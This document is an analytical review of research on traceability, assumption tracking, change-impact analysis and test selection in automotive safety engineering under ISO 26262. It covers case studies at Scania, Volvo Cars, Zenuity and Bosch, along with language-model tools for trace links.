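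Studies of traceability in the car industry have concentrated on links between requirements, designs, code and tests. For *Software Traceability in the Automotive Domain* (2018), Maro, Steghöfer and Staron spent between 90 minutes and four hours with each of seven people at one of the world's largest car-parts suppliers, in Germany. The participants demonstrated how they worked and then answered questions. The researchers had compiled 22 known traceability problems from published literature, and they found 17 of them at the company. The company had solved five of the 17 and partly solved six, and the other six remained.

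One of the partly solved problems was that engineers used eight different tools. To link an artefact in one tool to an artefact in another, they copied an identifier between the tools by hand, which took time and led to errors. If a carmaker sent requirements with links that the supplier's tools could not read, engineers also had to recreate those links.

All the interviewees thought traceability was expensive, and none had evidence of what it added to a project. They kept the links because they had to, mainly to satisfy Automotive SPICE, a scheme that carmakers use to assess their suppliers' development processes. The architects and developers wanted to use the links more but had no convenient way to follow them between tools. This matters for impact analysis because people who create links only for an assessor have little reason to notice when one goes out of date.

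The company did not want to generate links automatically because the available methods produced too many false links for safety work. In *Grand Challenges of Traceability*, Antoniol, Cleland-Huang and colleagues (2017) acknowledged that industry in general had made little use of their field's tools.

A broader study found similar problems to those reported by the seven people at one supplier, who may not be typical. Wohlrab, Knauss and colleagues interviewed 24 people from 15 projects in Sweden and Germany, several of them in the car industry, for *Collaborative traceability management* (2018). The interviewees' main difficulties were working across team and tool boundaries, convincing colleagues of the benefits of traceability, and keeping links up to date. The study also found that good links helped people in different places to communicate, a benefit that the supplier's engineers had largely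 missed.

For *Why and How Your Traceability Should Evolve*, Wohlrab, Pelliccione and colleagues (2020) followed Zenuity, a Swedish supplier of highly critical vehicle software, for three years and interviewed six people. Zenuity had more than 200,000 trace links and managed most of them by hand. It had 60 to 70 component teams of six to eight people, or roughly 360 to 560 links per person. One of the researchers worked for Zenuity and another for the company that sold Zenuity its traceability tool, so they knew the work closely but had an interest in presenting it well.

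At Zenuity, people within a team could make changes quickly and discuss them in person, but links to a customer's requirements had version numbers, and the company discussed changes to them in formal meetings. In one example, the hazard is that a car detects an object late because of a transmission delay. A safety goal about delay connects this hazard to the software that calculates the object's relative speed, and the engineers involved meet to discuss the actual values. These discussions can keep engineers aware of an assumption about delay even if it has no record of its own, but only while the same people attend the meetings.

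### Whether the analyses were right

Engineers can report how long an analysis took, what got in the way and which tools they used, but they can't reliably report the effects they missed, because they usually don't know they missed anything. One interviewee at the control-systems company said of his own analyses, "I'm not sure whether my answers are true or not". He explained that nobody else was checking, so he was the judge. A junior colleague suggested that developers review each other's analyses before submitting them, as they already did with code.

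Borg and colleagues also looked for objective measures in the company's records. They first calculated the time between a developer receiving an issue and submitting the analysis, but interviewees said this mostly reflected priorities and other work. They then counted how often developers had revised an analysis, assuming that difficult ones need more corrections. Some interviewees agreed, but others said many of their revisions only fixed typing errors. To measure accuracy, researchers would have to compare the effects listed in an analysis with those found later.

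Automatic checks on links do not fill this gap. Zenuity ran more than 40 quality checks for missing links, inconsistent versions and links that broke its rules. At the German supplier, software could find requirements without links, but people had to judge whether existing links were correct. Checks like these could confirm that A-12 has links, but not that it is still true.

### Work that mostly ended at launch

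All five studies date from 2020 or earlier, and the survey answers are more than a decade old. About half of the survey's respondents (43 of 84) had analysed changes to a new system during its development in most or every project, but only 19 had done so during maintenance. Two-fifths had never done an impact analysis to re-certify a system for a different operating context, the survey's nearest equivalent to widening an ODD. Analysing changes during maintenance and for new operating contexts is routine for an automated driving system with a release every few weeks. The figures on manual work may also be out of date, since engineers now have much better software for searching documents.

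The estimate of 50 to 100 hours also comes from a company where development has a clear end. Early in a project, its engineers combined many changes into one large analysis. Once the code was complete, they treated every change as a bug fix that needed its own analysis, and some developers wrote an analysis almost every day. A carmaker that keeps releasing new driving functions never quite reaches that final stage. It can analyse each change separately, which takes more hours, or analyse a whole release at once and risk overlooking a small change to an assumption among hundreds of other changes.

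Developers at the control-systems company sometimes had to update old analyses, which also took considerable time and effort. The junior developer who described this was referring to analyses half a year old. An automated driving system might have several releases in that time.

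## What company case studies have found

The control-systems company's report form had no question about assumptions. Scania, a Swedish truck maker, instead built a design process around assumptions. *ATRIUM* (Mohan, Roos and colleagues, 2017) describes this process and its first use, on a truck that drives itself on highways. Two of the paper's five authors worked at Scania and the others at KTH, a technical university in Stockholm.

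### Why the assumptions come before the safety requirements

Under ISO 26262, engineers derive functional safety requirements "taking into account the preliminary architectural assumptions", which are the team's beliefs at that point about the vehicle's components and how they connect. For example, if a truck must stay in its lane after a camera failure, an engineer has to assign that requirement to another component and assume that this component can find the lane. If it can't, the team has to redo part of the safety concept.

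Mohan and colleagues worked with the 2011 edition of ISO 26262, which never formally defined these assumptions. Published examples therefore varied, with some teams describing hardware, others software or abstract functions, and one including the installation space. In aviation, by contrast, the ARP4754A guidelines explicitly require developers to track the assumptions behind architectural decisions.

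Truck makers also reuse most of their components to save money, but ISO 26262 works from the top down, which suits a new system better. A modern vehicle can have 100 control units and 300 functions, too many for any architect to know in detail. Companies therefore tended to settle architectural questions by consensus among experts. The result depended on which experts took part, and they did not usually record their reasons.

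Mohan and colleagues give the example of a Level 3 truck that gives its driver ten seconds' notice before handing back control. The architects have to decide how the truck will stay in its lane for those ten seconds if a blown fuse disables the forward camera it uses to find the lane markings.

| Option | Drawback |
|---|---|
| More accurate GPS, combined with data about the road | Can be very expensive |
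| Side radars that follow features such as sound barriers | Less accurate, and works only on some roads |
| Always driving behind another vehicle | Restricts when the function can operate |
| Detailed maps and laser sensors | Can be very expensive |

Whichever option they choose, they choose it before anyone has tested it, and perhaps before they know whether the supplier can deliver in time.

### ATRIUM step by step

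ATRIUM lets architects carry on working without an answer, provided that they record what they assumed. One round goes as follows:

1. The architects collect the existing architecture, the company's technology plans and the results of any earlier round.
2. They choose the components and types of failure to study, and define what the vehicle should do after a failure.
3. They pair components with types of failure. Each pair, such as "gateway loses communication", is a failure case.
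4. For each failure case, they work out whether the existing vehicle would still behave as intended. If not, they write down one or more design alternatives.
5. When they lack a fact, they record a question for an expert and an assumption to use in the meantime. If the expert can't answer at once, the question becomes a task with a named expert and an agreed date.
6. Once they have analysed every failure case, they select design alternatives for the whole vehicle and record why they chose these and rejected the others. They wait until the end because one alternative may solve several failure cases.

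The round produces a revised architecture, a list of the assumptions it depends on, and a list of risks made up of the unfinished tasks.

Each assumption is linked to the failure cases that use it, which are linked to the design alternatives and then to the final selection. If an expert's answer contradicts an assumption, the architects mark it as invalid, add a corrected one and reopen every failure case linked to the old one. They never delete an assumption or a question, so a later reader can see what the team believed when it made a choice. When they add an assumption, they must also check whether it affects any failure case they have already analysed.

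Mohan and colleagues consider that this fulfils the ISO 26262 change-management process for the early architecture. That seems fair for the analysis, the decision and the rationale, but a company would still have to record the configuration that each change starts from.

ATRIUM gives an assumption only two states, valid and invalid. The invented record A-12 for the motorway pilot also lists limits of validity, such as a maximum speed of 60 km/h. An engineer who plans to raise the speed and finds the assumption marked "valid" in ATRIUM could easily stop checking, unless the original architects wrote the limit into the assumption's wording.

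### A truck that drives itself on the highway

Scania applied ATRIUM early in the development of a Level 3 highway function. The team began with an existing vehicle's architecture and added the changes Scania had already planned. It set one goal, with two stages, for the truck's behaviour after a failure. While the driver still has time to take over, the truck slows gradually and leaves more distance to other vehicles. If the driver does not respond in time, it stops in its lane. Some basic vision, braking and steering therefore had to survive any single failure. To keep the work manageable, the team left out combinations of independent failures.

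The team removed the components that the function did not need, which left about 25. These could stop working, lose power or lose communication, which gave about 80 failure cases. The existing design was inadequate in nine cases, and the architects found more than one possible solution for five of these.

One of the failure cases concerned a gateway that passes messages between two parts of the truck's network. If it failed, the truck might be unable to reach a safe stop. The architects could add a second communication path or give each part of the network a simple stopping function. They might also be able to move components to another part of the network, if that part had enough capacity. The network expert needed to run load tests to find out, so the architects turned the question into a task and continued with an assumption.

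By the end of the first round, the team had collected about 40 questions. Experts had resolved 25, and about 10 had become tasks. Roughly 30% of the questions and tasks overturned an assumption and led to rework, which would be about a dozen if the share applies to all 40. Scania's architects were therefore wrong on nearly a third of the points they knew were guesses, even though they knew the platform well. The figure does not cover assumptions they did not recognise as guesses.

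Some of those came to light because a fairly new colleague was in the group. Mohan and colleagues recommend mixing people with different experience so that the group takes less for granted. This advice is easy to follow, and a company could do so without adopting the rest of ATRIUM.

A control group of architects who analysed the same function in the traditional way produced comparable results, but these lacked documentation and traceability. On this evidence, the process gave Scania a better record of its reasoning, but it is unclear whether it improved the truck itself. However, safety engineers who took part in workshops judged the resulting architectural assumptions better than those from earlier methods.

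Mohan and colleagues also report faster impact analysis and shorter development times. These are the opinions of ATRIUM's users, because Scania had no measurements of the process it replaced. The first round took a lot of manual work in ordinary office software, and later rounds took less. Scania then made ATRIUM standard for safety-critical systems with a high degree of automation. The company evidently thought the effort worthwhile, though two of ATRIUM's developers worked there.

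### Old trucks and the missing driver

*Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (Mohan, 2018) presents ATRIUM as part of a wider method for adding automation to an existing truck. A single Scania truck from 2013 had about 1,400 functional elements, with some 15,000 communication links between them.

Many of these older parts depend on a driver in ways that nobody needed to write down. If a short circuit in the entertainment system starts a fire, a driver will notice the smoke and pull over, but an automated truck needs a sensor to detect it. The driver also helped to keep ASILs low, so without one who can act at once, the same brake component may have to meet stricter requirements than its developers worked to. Mohan concludes that manufacturers must reanalyse old components before reusing them in an automated vehicle.

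One part of the method reduces how many assumptions architects must make about old components. Control units already run diagnostic tests on themselves and store a code when they find a fault. The specifications for these tests link each detectable fault to its effect on the vehicle, so architects can look up how an old component fails.

Mohan gives an example of an assumption that later turns out to be false. A truck's safety case relies on a side camera and a radar watching the same area, each as a backup for the other. Testing then shows that in some markets, road spray blinds the camera 40% of the time. This leaves the truck without a backup for much of the time, even though the camera has not failed in the ordinary sense. Moving the camera could disrupt the software that recognises objects, and the longer cable could cause new errors. A wiper would use more power and need a control unit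 with its own safety requirements. Unless the architects recorded that the safety case depends on both sensors working, the spray looks like an image-quality problem rather than a safety problem.

Mohan carried out several case studies with senior architects at Scania. The method revealed component failures that the existing architecture could not handle and that earlier, less systematic reviews had missed. This is a stronger result than the comparison with the control group, but a second review can find new gaps whatever method the reviewers use. Scania commissioned a prototype tool and began to use it in automation projects. Mohan assumed that the requirements were correct and did not explicitly consider product variants. The studies also stopped at the concept phase, so they do not cover changes to trucks already on the road.

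### Volvo Cars and the cost of each release

Nouri, Berger and Törner (2022), in *An Industrial Experience Report about Challenges from Continuous Monitoring, Improvement, and Deployment*, examine what happens after launch. Two of the three worked at Volvo Cars. They interviewed eight people from the car industry, including a solution architect, a product owner and a verification engineer, for about an hour each, and combined the answers with standards, regulations and earlier research. They report nine challenges but cite a clause number only for the first. For the others, the table gives the 2018 clauses that cover the same subjects.

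| Challenge | Why it slows a release | ISO 26262 clause |
|---|---|---|
| Impact analysis and tailoring | Every change needs an analysis before work starts | Part 2, clause 6 |
| Updating top-level requirements | A HARA takes several weeks to months | Part 3, clause 6 |
| Effects between disciplines | A security measure can violate a safety requirement | Part 2, clause 5 |
| Hardware limits | A new function may need sensors that cars already sold do not have | Part 9, clause 5, if the team splits an ASIL between components |
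| Safety analyses | A design change can make fault trees and similar analyses out of date | Part 9, clause 8 |
| Software architecture | New interfaces mean new analyses, requirements and tests | Part 6, clause 7 |
| Verification | The team must show that unchanged parts still work | Part 8, clause 9 |
| Validation | A wider ODD may need validating again | Part 4, clause 8 |
| Safety argument | The evidence is in many different tools | Part 2, 6.4.8 |

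Even a slight adjustment to the speed range would require a revised or new HARA. If that takes two months and the company releases software every four weeks, two releases go out before the analysis is finished. Companies may therefore collect several changes and analyse them together. Nouri and colleagues point out that this delays the release of each change, and also the road data that developers are waiting for. That data could also show whether the assumptions behind the previous release still hold, so a company that batches changes to save effort on impact analysis may find its mistakes later.

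The clauses account for only part of the delay. ISO 26262 requires a HARA, but it does not require the analysis to take months or companies to spread their evidence over many tools. Interviewees found it hard to keep safety requirements traceable between departments, and a safety argument in ordinary prose was hard to keep up to date between releases. A company could improve both without any change to the standard. Hardware is a harder problem. If a higher speed limit requires a longer-range sensor, as it did for the fictional motorway pilot, the company cannot supply it through an over-the-air update.

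The interviewees came from the researchers' professional contacts. The researchers also showed the interviewees a list of general challenges and asked for comments, which probably made those challenges more prominent in the answers. They took notes rather than recording the interviews, but checked the main points with each person afterwards. They do not report how many of the eight interviewees raised each challenge, and "weeks to months" is an estimate from experience, not a measurement. None of the four interview questions was about finding or reusing an old assumption.

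The Swedish innovation agency Vinnova has supported further work at Volvo Cars with a grant of about 4.6 million kronor for a project on rapid and continuous deployment, running from November 2021 to November 2026 (Vinnova, *ASSERTED*). In a literature review, *The DevSafeOps Dilemma*, Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2025) write that manufacturers need to keep developing continuously to stay competitive, but that releasing a system without enough confidence in it can delay deployment or end the project. Nouri (2026), in *Accelerating DevSafeOps for Autonomous Driving via Generative-AI and Synthetic Data*, adapts an existing safety analysis for use by several companies at once and tries language models for drafting a HARA, among other things. Most of these methods help engineers produce new analyses, code or training data faster. That would relieve the bottleneck the interviewees described,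 but it would also leave engineers with more old analyses to search.

### Swedish research on continuous releases

RISE's *SALIENCE4CAV* explains that a safety argument has to be complete and consistent for every update. RISE, a Swedish research institute, coordinated the project from 2021 to 2023 with a budget of 18 million kronor. Its partners included Zenseact and Veoneer, which develop driving software and safety systems, and Epiroc, which makes mining vehicles. According to SAFER's *SALIENCE4CAV*, the plan covered continuously updated safety cases, the use of field data, and product variants.

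The project built on earlier work. *Continuous Deployment for Dependable Systems with Continuous Assurance Cases* (Borg, Blom and colleagues, 2019) argues that traditional safety cases are hard to maintain when a product has many variants and frequent new versions. It proposes updating and assessing the case in small steps alongside development. *ESPLANADE* (Warg, 2020) reports on the predecessor project, which produced the quantitative risk norm and used safety contracts to allow continuous updates.

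A safety contract states what a component guarantees and what it assumes about its surroundings. The front sensor in the motorway pilot might guarantee a detection range of 160 m, provided its lens is clean. If a new software version still meets the guarantee and the lens is clean, the braking team does not have to reopen its analysis. The retrained network would break the contract in low sun, but the team would discover this only by testing for it.

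Vinnova's *SALIENCE4CAV*, a summary by the project's members, lists 15 publications, which cover cautious driving, safe stopping manoeuvres, safety contracts for frequent releases, and the detection of camera images unlike those in the training data. A car that detects such images is in effect checking one of its developers' assumptions while it drives.

The members worked mainly at a theoretical level, with some simulations. They validated the results through peer review, presentations and feedback from the industrial partners. That is reasonable for early research, and the partners' feedback should have ruled out ideas that no company could use. But these methods provide much weaker evidence than following an assumption through a year of software releases.

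Industry authors were still asking for much the same things in 2024. In *DevOps Safety*, Cassel, Beckman and colleagues (2024) argue that automated driving needs DevOps, a practice from cloud software in which data from systems in use feeds into frequent new releases. The twelve authors work at KTH and at companies including Scania, the car-parts supplier Magna and the truck company Einride. They write that much of the analysis for each release, including judging what a change affects, is still manual. They estimate that simply adding DevOps to traditional safety work would mean lead times of many months at best and years at worst.

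One research agenda proposes a single information model that describes functions, requirements, safety properties and solutions in a formal language, from the whole driving system down to hardware and software. A program could then find the effects of a change and help update the safety case with each release. The agenda also calls for manufacturers to plan which data to collect from vehicles. It contains no trial or results.

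Four of the position paper's twelve authors worked at Scania, which had made ATRIUM standard practice seven years earlier. ATRIUM deals with early architecture, while the paper covers the whole life of a vehicle, so this does not mean ATRIUM had failed. But a good list of assumptions from the concept phase evidently did not make later impact analysis automatic.

### Change-impact links at Bosch

Bosch, the German car-parts supplier, has tried a smaller version of such a model with Fraunhofer IESE, a German research institute for software engineering. This account comes from the institute, which also built the tool.

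The institute's engineers reviewed how Bosch's safety engineers worked and found many situations in ISO 26262 development where change impact analysis would help. Bosch supplied an example system, which the institute converted into a "Digital Dependability Identity", a digital model that contains the relevant parts of a system and its safety analyses, such as the HARA. The engineers added links that describe how a change to one part of the model affects others, then built a browser-based tool and evaluated it on the example system.

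Keeping the design and the HARA in one model would help with the scattered evidence that Volvo Cars' researchers described. Fraunhofer IESE gives no figures for effects found, effects missed or hours saved. An example system is also easier to model than a live project, where several departments may change their documents in the same week and someone has to update the model to match.

### Whether anyone went back to a recorded assumption

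A record of an assumption is useful when someone needs it later, especially someone who was not there when the team wrote it. The case studies offer little evidence of such use.

| Case | What the work produced | Later use of a recorded assumption |
|---|---|---|
| ATRIUM at Scania | Lists of assumptions, questions, risks and rejected options | Yes, but by the same team in the same round |
| Mohan's wider studies at Scania | A method for old components and a prototype tool | None described |
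| Volvo Cars | Nine challenges from interviews and literature | Not studied |
| SALIENCE4CAV | Principles and methods, mainly theoretical | None described |
| Cassel and colleagues | A research agenda | None |
| Bosch and Fraunhofer IESE | A model with change-impact links and a web tool | None described, only a trial on an example system |

ATRIUM comes closest. When experts overturned an assumption, the architects had links to the failure cases they needed to reanalyse. But the architects were correcting their own recent work and could probably have remembered much of it. Mohan and colleagues write that the records also let architects return to a rejected option, but do not describe anyone doing so.

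These cases also provide no evidence that recording assumptions saves money or prevents accidents. Mohan and colleagues drew up 18 requirements for ATRIUM, designed it to meet them, applied it to one function and then judged that it had met them. This is a normal way to develop a method, but the inventors know the method better than later users will, and they want it to succeed. A company that tried something similar and gave it up would also have little reason to publish.

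It is difficult to judge whether tracking assumptions saves time, because the work comes before any savings. If, for illustration, each of Scania's 40 questions had taken two hours to write, link and close, later engineers would have to save 80 hours of searching and rework to break even, and nobody could have measured those savings in 2017. The effect on safety is even harder to judge because serious failures are rare, so a truck project could run for years without an accident whether or not it kept a list of assumptions. Companies also change their tools, staff and suppliers in the meantime, and any of these changes could explain a better or worse safety record.

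Scania could run a more direct test with its old lists. Researchers would pick assumptions that have since proved false and ask engineers who did not work on the original project to find everything those assumptions affected. Half the engineers would get the full records, and the other half would get only the requirements and test reports. The researchers could then record what each group missed and how long it took.

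## What tests of tools for impact analysis have found

Researchers can test an impact analysis tool by taking a change whose effects experts have already worked out and comparing the tool's list of effects with the experts' list. Only some tools have been tested this way. For others, the inventors have published little more than a worked example.

### Precision and recall

Recall is the share of affected items that a tool finds, and precision is the share of the items it lists that are affected.

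recall = affected items found / all affected items

precision = affected items found / all items on the list

When the fictional motorway pilot went from 60 to 130 km/h, the search along the impact arrows returned nine artefacts. All of them needed work except the display message M-08. This example assumes that no other items were affected. A more selective tool might drop M-08, but it might also drop the backup controller BC-3, which needed work, because its code and time limit have not changed.

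| | Search along the links | Selective tool |
|---|---|---|
| Items on the list | 9 | 7 |
| Affected items found | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Precision | 89% | 100% |
| Recall | 100% | 88% |
| F1 score | 94% | 93% |

The tools have almost equal F1 scores, which combine precision and recall (2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)), but their mistakes have very different consequences. An engineer can read a false alarm such as M-08 and dismiss it in a few minutes. If BC-3 is missing, people reading the list can't tell, so nobody asks the supplier to reassess it, and a controller built to ASIL C goes into a car that needs ASIL D.

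False alarms still matter, because an engineer who has dismissed many in a row may dismiss the next warning without reading it. Recall figures can also be too high, because experts compile the list of affected items and a tool loses no points for missing an effect that they overlooked.

### Computing the affected part of a safety case

Kokaly, Salay and colleagues (2017), in *Safety Case Impact Assessment in Automotive Software Systems*, start from a tool that is meant to miss nothing and try to reduce its false alarms. Their algorithm needs models of the system before and after the change, a list of what engineers added, deleted or modified, the safety case in Goal Structuring Notation, and the trace links between system and safety case. It then works as follows:

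1. It extends the list of changed parts to every part of the system that depends on them. Computer scientists call this slicing.
2. It follows the trace links from all these parts to the safety case.
3. It marks an element "revise" if the element refers directly to something deleted or modified, because the wording may be out of date. It marks the other elements it has reached "recheck", because they may no longer be true or valid.
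4. It spreads the "recheck" marks through the argument, partly by rules adapted from Kelly and McDermid. Whatever remains gets the mark "reuse".

The researchers call the algorithm sound, meaning it misses no affected element (100% recall). This holds only if the trace links are complete. In their example, the algorithm marks one claim "reuse" because it has no link to any component. It would also mark a claim "reuse" if someone forgot to create its link.

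The example, from Part 10 of ISO 26262, is a power sliding door that may only open at speeds up to 15 km/h. A control unit checks the speed before it powers the door's motor, and a redundant switch independently cuts the power above that speed. When a team removes the switch, the algorithm marks eight elements of the safety case "revise" and four "recheck".

Kokaly and colleagues propose six techniques for avoiding unnecessary work:

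| Technique | Work it avoids | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Link single terms instead of whole claims | Revising parts of a claim that concern unchanged components | Only the words "redundant switch" need attention |
| Record which types of change matter to each link | Revising a claim after an irrelevant change | A new door state, "stuck", does not affect a claim about an open door |
| Use the logic of the argument | Rechecking a claim that has another sufficient support | One of several alternative supports is in doubt |
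| Separate revising from rechecking | Rechecking a claim after a change of wording | A component gets a new name |
| Recognise stronger evidence | Rechecking a claim whose evidence has improved | Tests now show 100% accuracy, and the claim needs 90% |
| Apply the ASIL rules | Rechecking a claim when only its ASIL changes | Without the switch, a requirement on the control unit goes from ASIL B to C |

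One claim in the safety case is that the speed sensor's control unit sends accurate speed information to the redundant switch. It contains three linked terms: the control unit, the vehicle speed and the switch. The researchers assume that each revision takes two units of effort and each recheck takes one. Without the first technique, an engineer has to revise the claim and all three terms, which takes 2 × (1 + 3) = 8 units. With it, the engineer revises only the claim and one term, which takes 2 × (1 + 1) = 4. For the whole safety case, the effort falls from 48 units to 28.

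This is a demonstration on a textbook system, and the units are invented. The researchers calculated the saving for the first technique only and left a trial on a large industrial example for later.

Several of the techniques also reduce false alarms at the risk of missing real effects. An expert has to record in advance which types of change matter to which links, and a wrong entry hides a real effect. A small difference in wording could easily lead to such an error. In the door example, the new "stuck" state would matter if the claim were about a door that is "not closed" instead of one that is "open". The algorithm also can't tell when a new component calls for a new claim, which is a serious gap for automated vehicles whose updates add functions.

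### Checking the safety case against the models

In *Checkable Safety Cases*, Cârlan, Petrișor and colleagues consider that approach too cautious. Their tool, FASTEN.Safe, warns engineers only when particular types of change affect particular types of claim. This requires engineers to build parts of the safety case from standard claims. For example, a claim of the type "this requirement is satisfied" links directly to the requirement in the engineering model, so a program can identify what the claim is about without interpreting a sentence.

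The researchers illustrate the checks with a system that drives a car through city intersections, using cameras, radar and laser sensors. Its engineers make several changes, and the tool responds to each:

- They delete the requirement to detect potholes and small objects. The tool warns that a claim in the safety case now refers to nothing.
- They add a requirement for short-range cameras. The tool warns that the safety case contains no argument that the system meets it.
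- They add a requirement with no trace to the safety goal it is supposed to support. The tool warns that the requirement can't count towards that goal.
- They change "medium range zone" to "long range zone" in a sensor requirement. The tool marks the old verification results as outdated.

Another check tests whether engineers have split an ASIL correctly between components. These warnings also suggest a repair, which a simple "recheck" mark does not. But the tool gives no warning if nobody has defined a check for that type of change. The researchers suggest using the more cautious algorithm of Kokaly and colleagues in such cases, which seems right because the two methods have opposite weaknesses.

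There is no measured test of tools for impact analysis. *Checkable Safety Cases* gives no counts of correct warnings, false alarms or missed effects. It lists several obstacles to practical use: many companies keep their safety documents as plain text, the documents are in different tools, and a company may have to show that the checking tool itself is reliable enough for safety work.

Checks on the ODD were still only planned. The researchers expect that fast development will allow only certain types of change, and they call changes to the operating context "usually undesirable" because such changes affect the whole argument. However, new releases of an automated driving system are often meant to widen its ODD.

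Machine-learning components need a different trigger. Retraining the motorway pilot's perception network changes no requirement or diagram, so it would trigger none of the checks above. Engineers could extend the method by linking each claim about the network to the versions of its training data, test data and weights. When any of these versions changed, the method would mark the test results as outdated, including those for low sun. The team would then have found the shorter detection range, provided that it repeated every outdated test. But every retraining would make every result outdated, so the method would not help engineers decide which tests to run first.

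### Contracts that stop a change from spreading

Safety contracts, which state what an element guarantees and what it assumes, can help decide where an analysis can stop. Oertel and Rettberg developed an early version of this idea in *Reducing Re-Verification Effort by Requirement-based Change Management*, soon after the first edition of ISO 26262. Their tool checks whether the detailed requirements together still fulfil the requirement above them. If they do, the change spreads no further in that direction.

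In one example, a system has 100 ms to respond, and its engineers have divided this among three parts, with limits of 30, 20 and 40 ms. The first part turns out to need 50 ms, which brings the total to 110 ms, so the check fails. But the third part consists of two steps that need only 20 and 10 ms. If the engineers reduce its limit from 40 to 30 ms, the total falls to 100 ms and the check passes, without changes to any other part's software.

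Oertel and Rettberg tried the tool on an anti-lock braking system and report that it saved more than 80% of the verification work for some changes, but they say reliable figures would require testing more systems. They do not report how many effects the tool missed. The method covers only functions and timing, so it would not detect, for example, that a faster processor heats the component beside it.

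*Contracts-based Maintenance of Safety Cases* (Jaradat, 2018) extends contracts to vehicles and other systems in use. Engineers take thresholds from selected safety requirements, write them into contracts and compare them with operational data. A mismatch shows that the system no longer behaves as its designers assumed, and engineers can follow the contract's link to the safety case to find which argument to reopen.

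Separating a contract's assumption from its guarantee also helps engineers find the cause of a problem. Suppose the contract for the motorway pilot's front sensor guarantees a range of 160 m if the lens is clean, but customers' cars start detecting stationary lorries only at 140 m. If the lenses are dirty, the assumption has failed and the manufacturer has to look at cleaning, but if they are clean, the sensor or its software has failed to meet the guarantee. The cars have to report both the range and the state of the lens for engineers to tell which has happened, so somebody must choose both measurements before the problem appears.

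Jaradat calls the finding preliminary and describes contracts as promising for safety case maintenance. The finding does not establish how many false assumptions a monitored fleet would reveal. A contract can also monitor only the thresholds that engineers have thought to include.

### Showing safety analysts why something changed

A list of the items affected by a change does not explain why a developer made it. In *Leveraging Traceability to Integrate Safety Analysis Artifacts into the Software Development Process*, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2023) want developers to record their reasons as they work and safety analysts to see those reasons beside the affected argument.

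The approach builds on SAFA, a tool that compares two versions of a system and draws the differences as a tree, with additions in green, deletions in red and modifications in blue. It links this tree to the fault tree (a diagram of how smaller failures combine into a dangerous one), and the fault tree to the safety case. When developers change a design decision connected to a fault, a form prompts them for their reasons, the alternatives and the arguments. A second form, inside the programming software, prompts them to justify each modified piece of code and shows which fault that code helps to prevent.

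The example is a fleet of search-and-rescue drones that must stay out of restricted airspace. Each drone originally checked the airspace data continuously while flying autonomously, but in the new design it checks only once each time it plans a new flight path, to save resources. The links connect this change to the fault "drone operates on stale restricted-airspace data", and that fault to the claim that the system keeps drones out of restricted airspace.

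An analyst who reads "more economical" learns why the developers wanted the change, but not why they thought it was safe. The new design depends on the unstated assumption that restrictions do not change between one flight plan and the next. If an authority closes an area for a rescue helicopter while a drone is in the air, the drone will not receive the new restriction. A fourth question on the form, "What must be true for this to be safe?", would draw out this assumption better than the other three.

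Agrawal and Cleland-Huang use the drones as an illustration. They describe their work as a preview, with the forms still in development, and they have not tested whether analysts who see the reasons make better decisions. This would be fairly easy to test by having two groups of analysts judge the same changes, one with the reasons and one without.

### Choosing tests after an over-the-air update

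After an impact analysis, a team has to decide which tests to repeat, and running all of them can take days. In *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates*, Bombarda, Carminati and colleagues (2026) measured how many failures a team would miss by running only some of them. The researchers, three of whom work at General Motors, built a simulation with seven types of vehicle, 22 driving scenarios and two functions. Adaptive cruise control had to keep the vehicle at least 20 m behind the one ahead, and lane keeping had to keep it within 1 m of the lane's centre. The full set of 224 tests took 59 hours, and the original software passed them all.

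The tool CRISP uses the safety margin from each test before the update. For example, a car that stayed 25 m behind the vehicle ahead had a margin of 5 m. CRISP can run the tests with the smallest margins first, and it can also leave tests out. If the margins of all seven vehicles in a scenario differed by less than a set threshold, it runs only the vehicle with the smallest margin and applies the result to the other six. On a simulated stretch of the Pacific Coast Highway, the margins differed by only 0.94, so CRISP could run only the pickup truck.

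The researchers compared CRISP's order of tests with a random order and with that of an existing method, AP-DISC, which starts with tests that produced sudden jumps in the signals. On a scale from 0 to 1, where a higher score means that failures appear earlier, CRISP averaged 0.74, AP-DISC 0.69 and random order 0.49. But AP-DISC reached the first failure sooner, after an average of 1.6 tests, against 3.0 for CRISP and 5.3 for random order. A team that stops a release at the first failure might therefore prefer AP-DISC.

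Skipping tests was riskier. The table shows the results at the highest threshold, where CRISP ran one vehicle per scenario. A failure counted as found even if CRISP skipped that test, as long as the vehicle it ran instead failed.

| Update | Tests that failed | Failures missed |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control uses only 10% of its braking force | 46 of 133 | 7 (15%) |
| Cruise control follows at 10 m instead of 20 m and brakes less hard | 23 of 133 | 1 (4%) |
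| Lane keeping uses only 10% of its steering capability | 33 of 91 | 6 (18%) |
| Lane keeping plans 7 steps ahead instead of 30 | 25 of 91 | 17 (68%) |
| Lane keeping receives a road-curvature signal cut to a tenth | 7 of 91 | 0 |

The team saved about four of 15 hours of computer time for each cruise control update and about three of 9.5 hours for each lane-keeping update. Saving three hours does not justify missing 17 of 25 failures. With lower thresholds, CRISP still saved time on the cruise control updates without missing any failures, but every setting that saved time missed at least one failure in the lane-keeping updates.

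CRISP selects tests on the assumption that vehicles which behaved alike before an update will behave alike after it. The worst result came from an update that made this safety assumption false. The update made lane keeping plan fewer steps ahead, and differences between the vehicles that had hardly mattered before became important.

All five updates made the software clearly worse, so failures were common and fairly easy to find. An ordinary release might fail only one or two tests. The tests also check only whether the software meets its requirements, so they can show that a car came closer than 20 m but not whether 20 m is safe at that speed.

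### Language models that find affected requirements

Language models can read requirements written in ordinary sentences, so they suit companies that have no formal models. They can also look for missing or incorrect trace links. In *TVR*, Briand and Hu (2025) gave a language model real automotive requirements and relevant material retrieved from a collection. The model judged existing links with 98.87% accuracy and was right in 85.50% of cases when it recovered missing ones.

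At the same accuracy, a model that checked Zenuity's 200,000 trace links would misclassify about 2,260 of them, without indicating which ones. About one in seven of the recovered links would be wrong. This is good enough for suggesting links to an engineer, but probably not for adding them to a safety case without review.

Other tools start from a change request and search for the requirements it affects. The tool in *LLM-Driven Cost-Effective Requirements Change Impact Analysis* (2025) found 85.7% of the affected requirements, and engineers had to inspect only 3.0% of all requirements. When the researchers added background knowledge about the system, the tool found 95.8%, and engineers had to inspect 3.4%. The tool used GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

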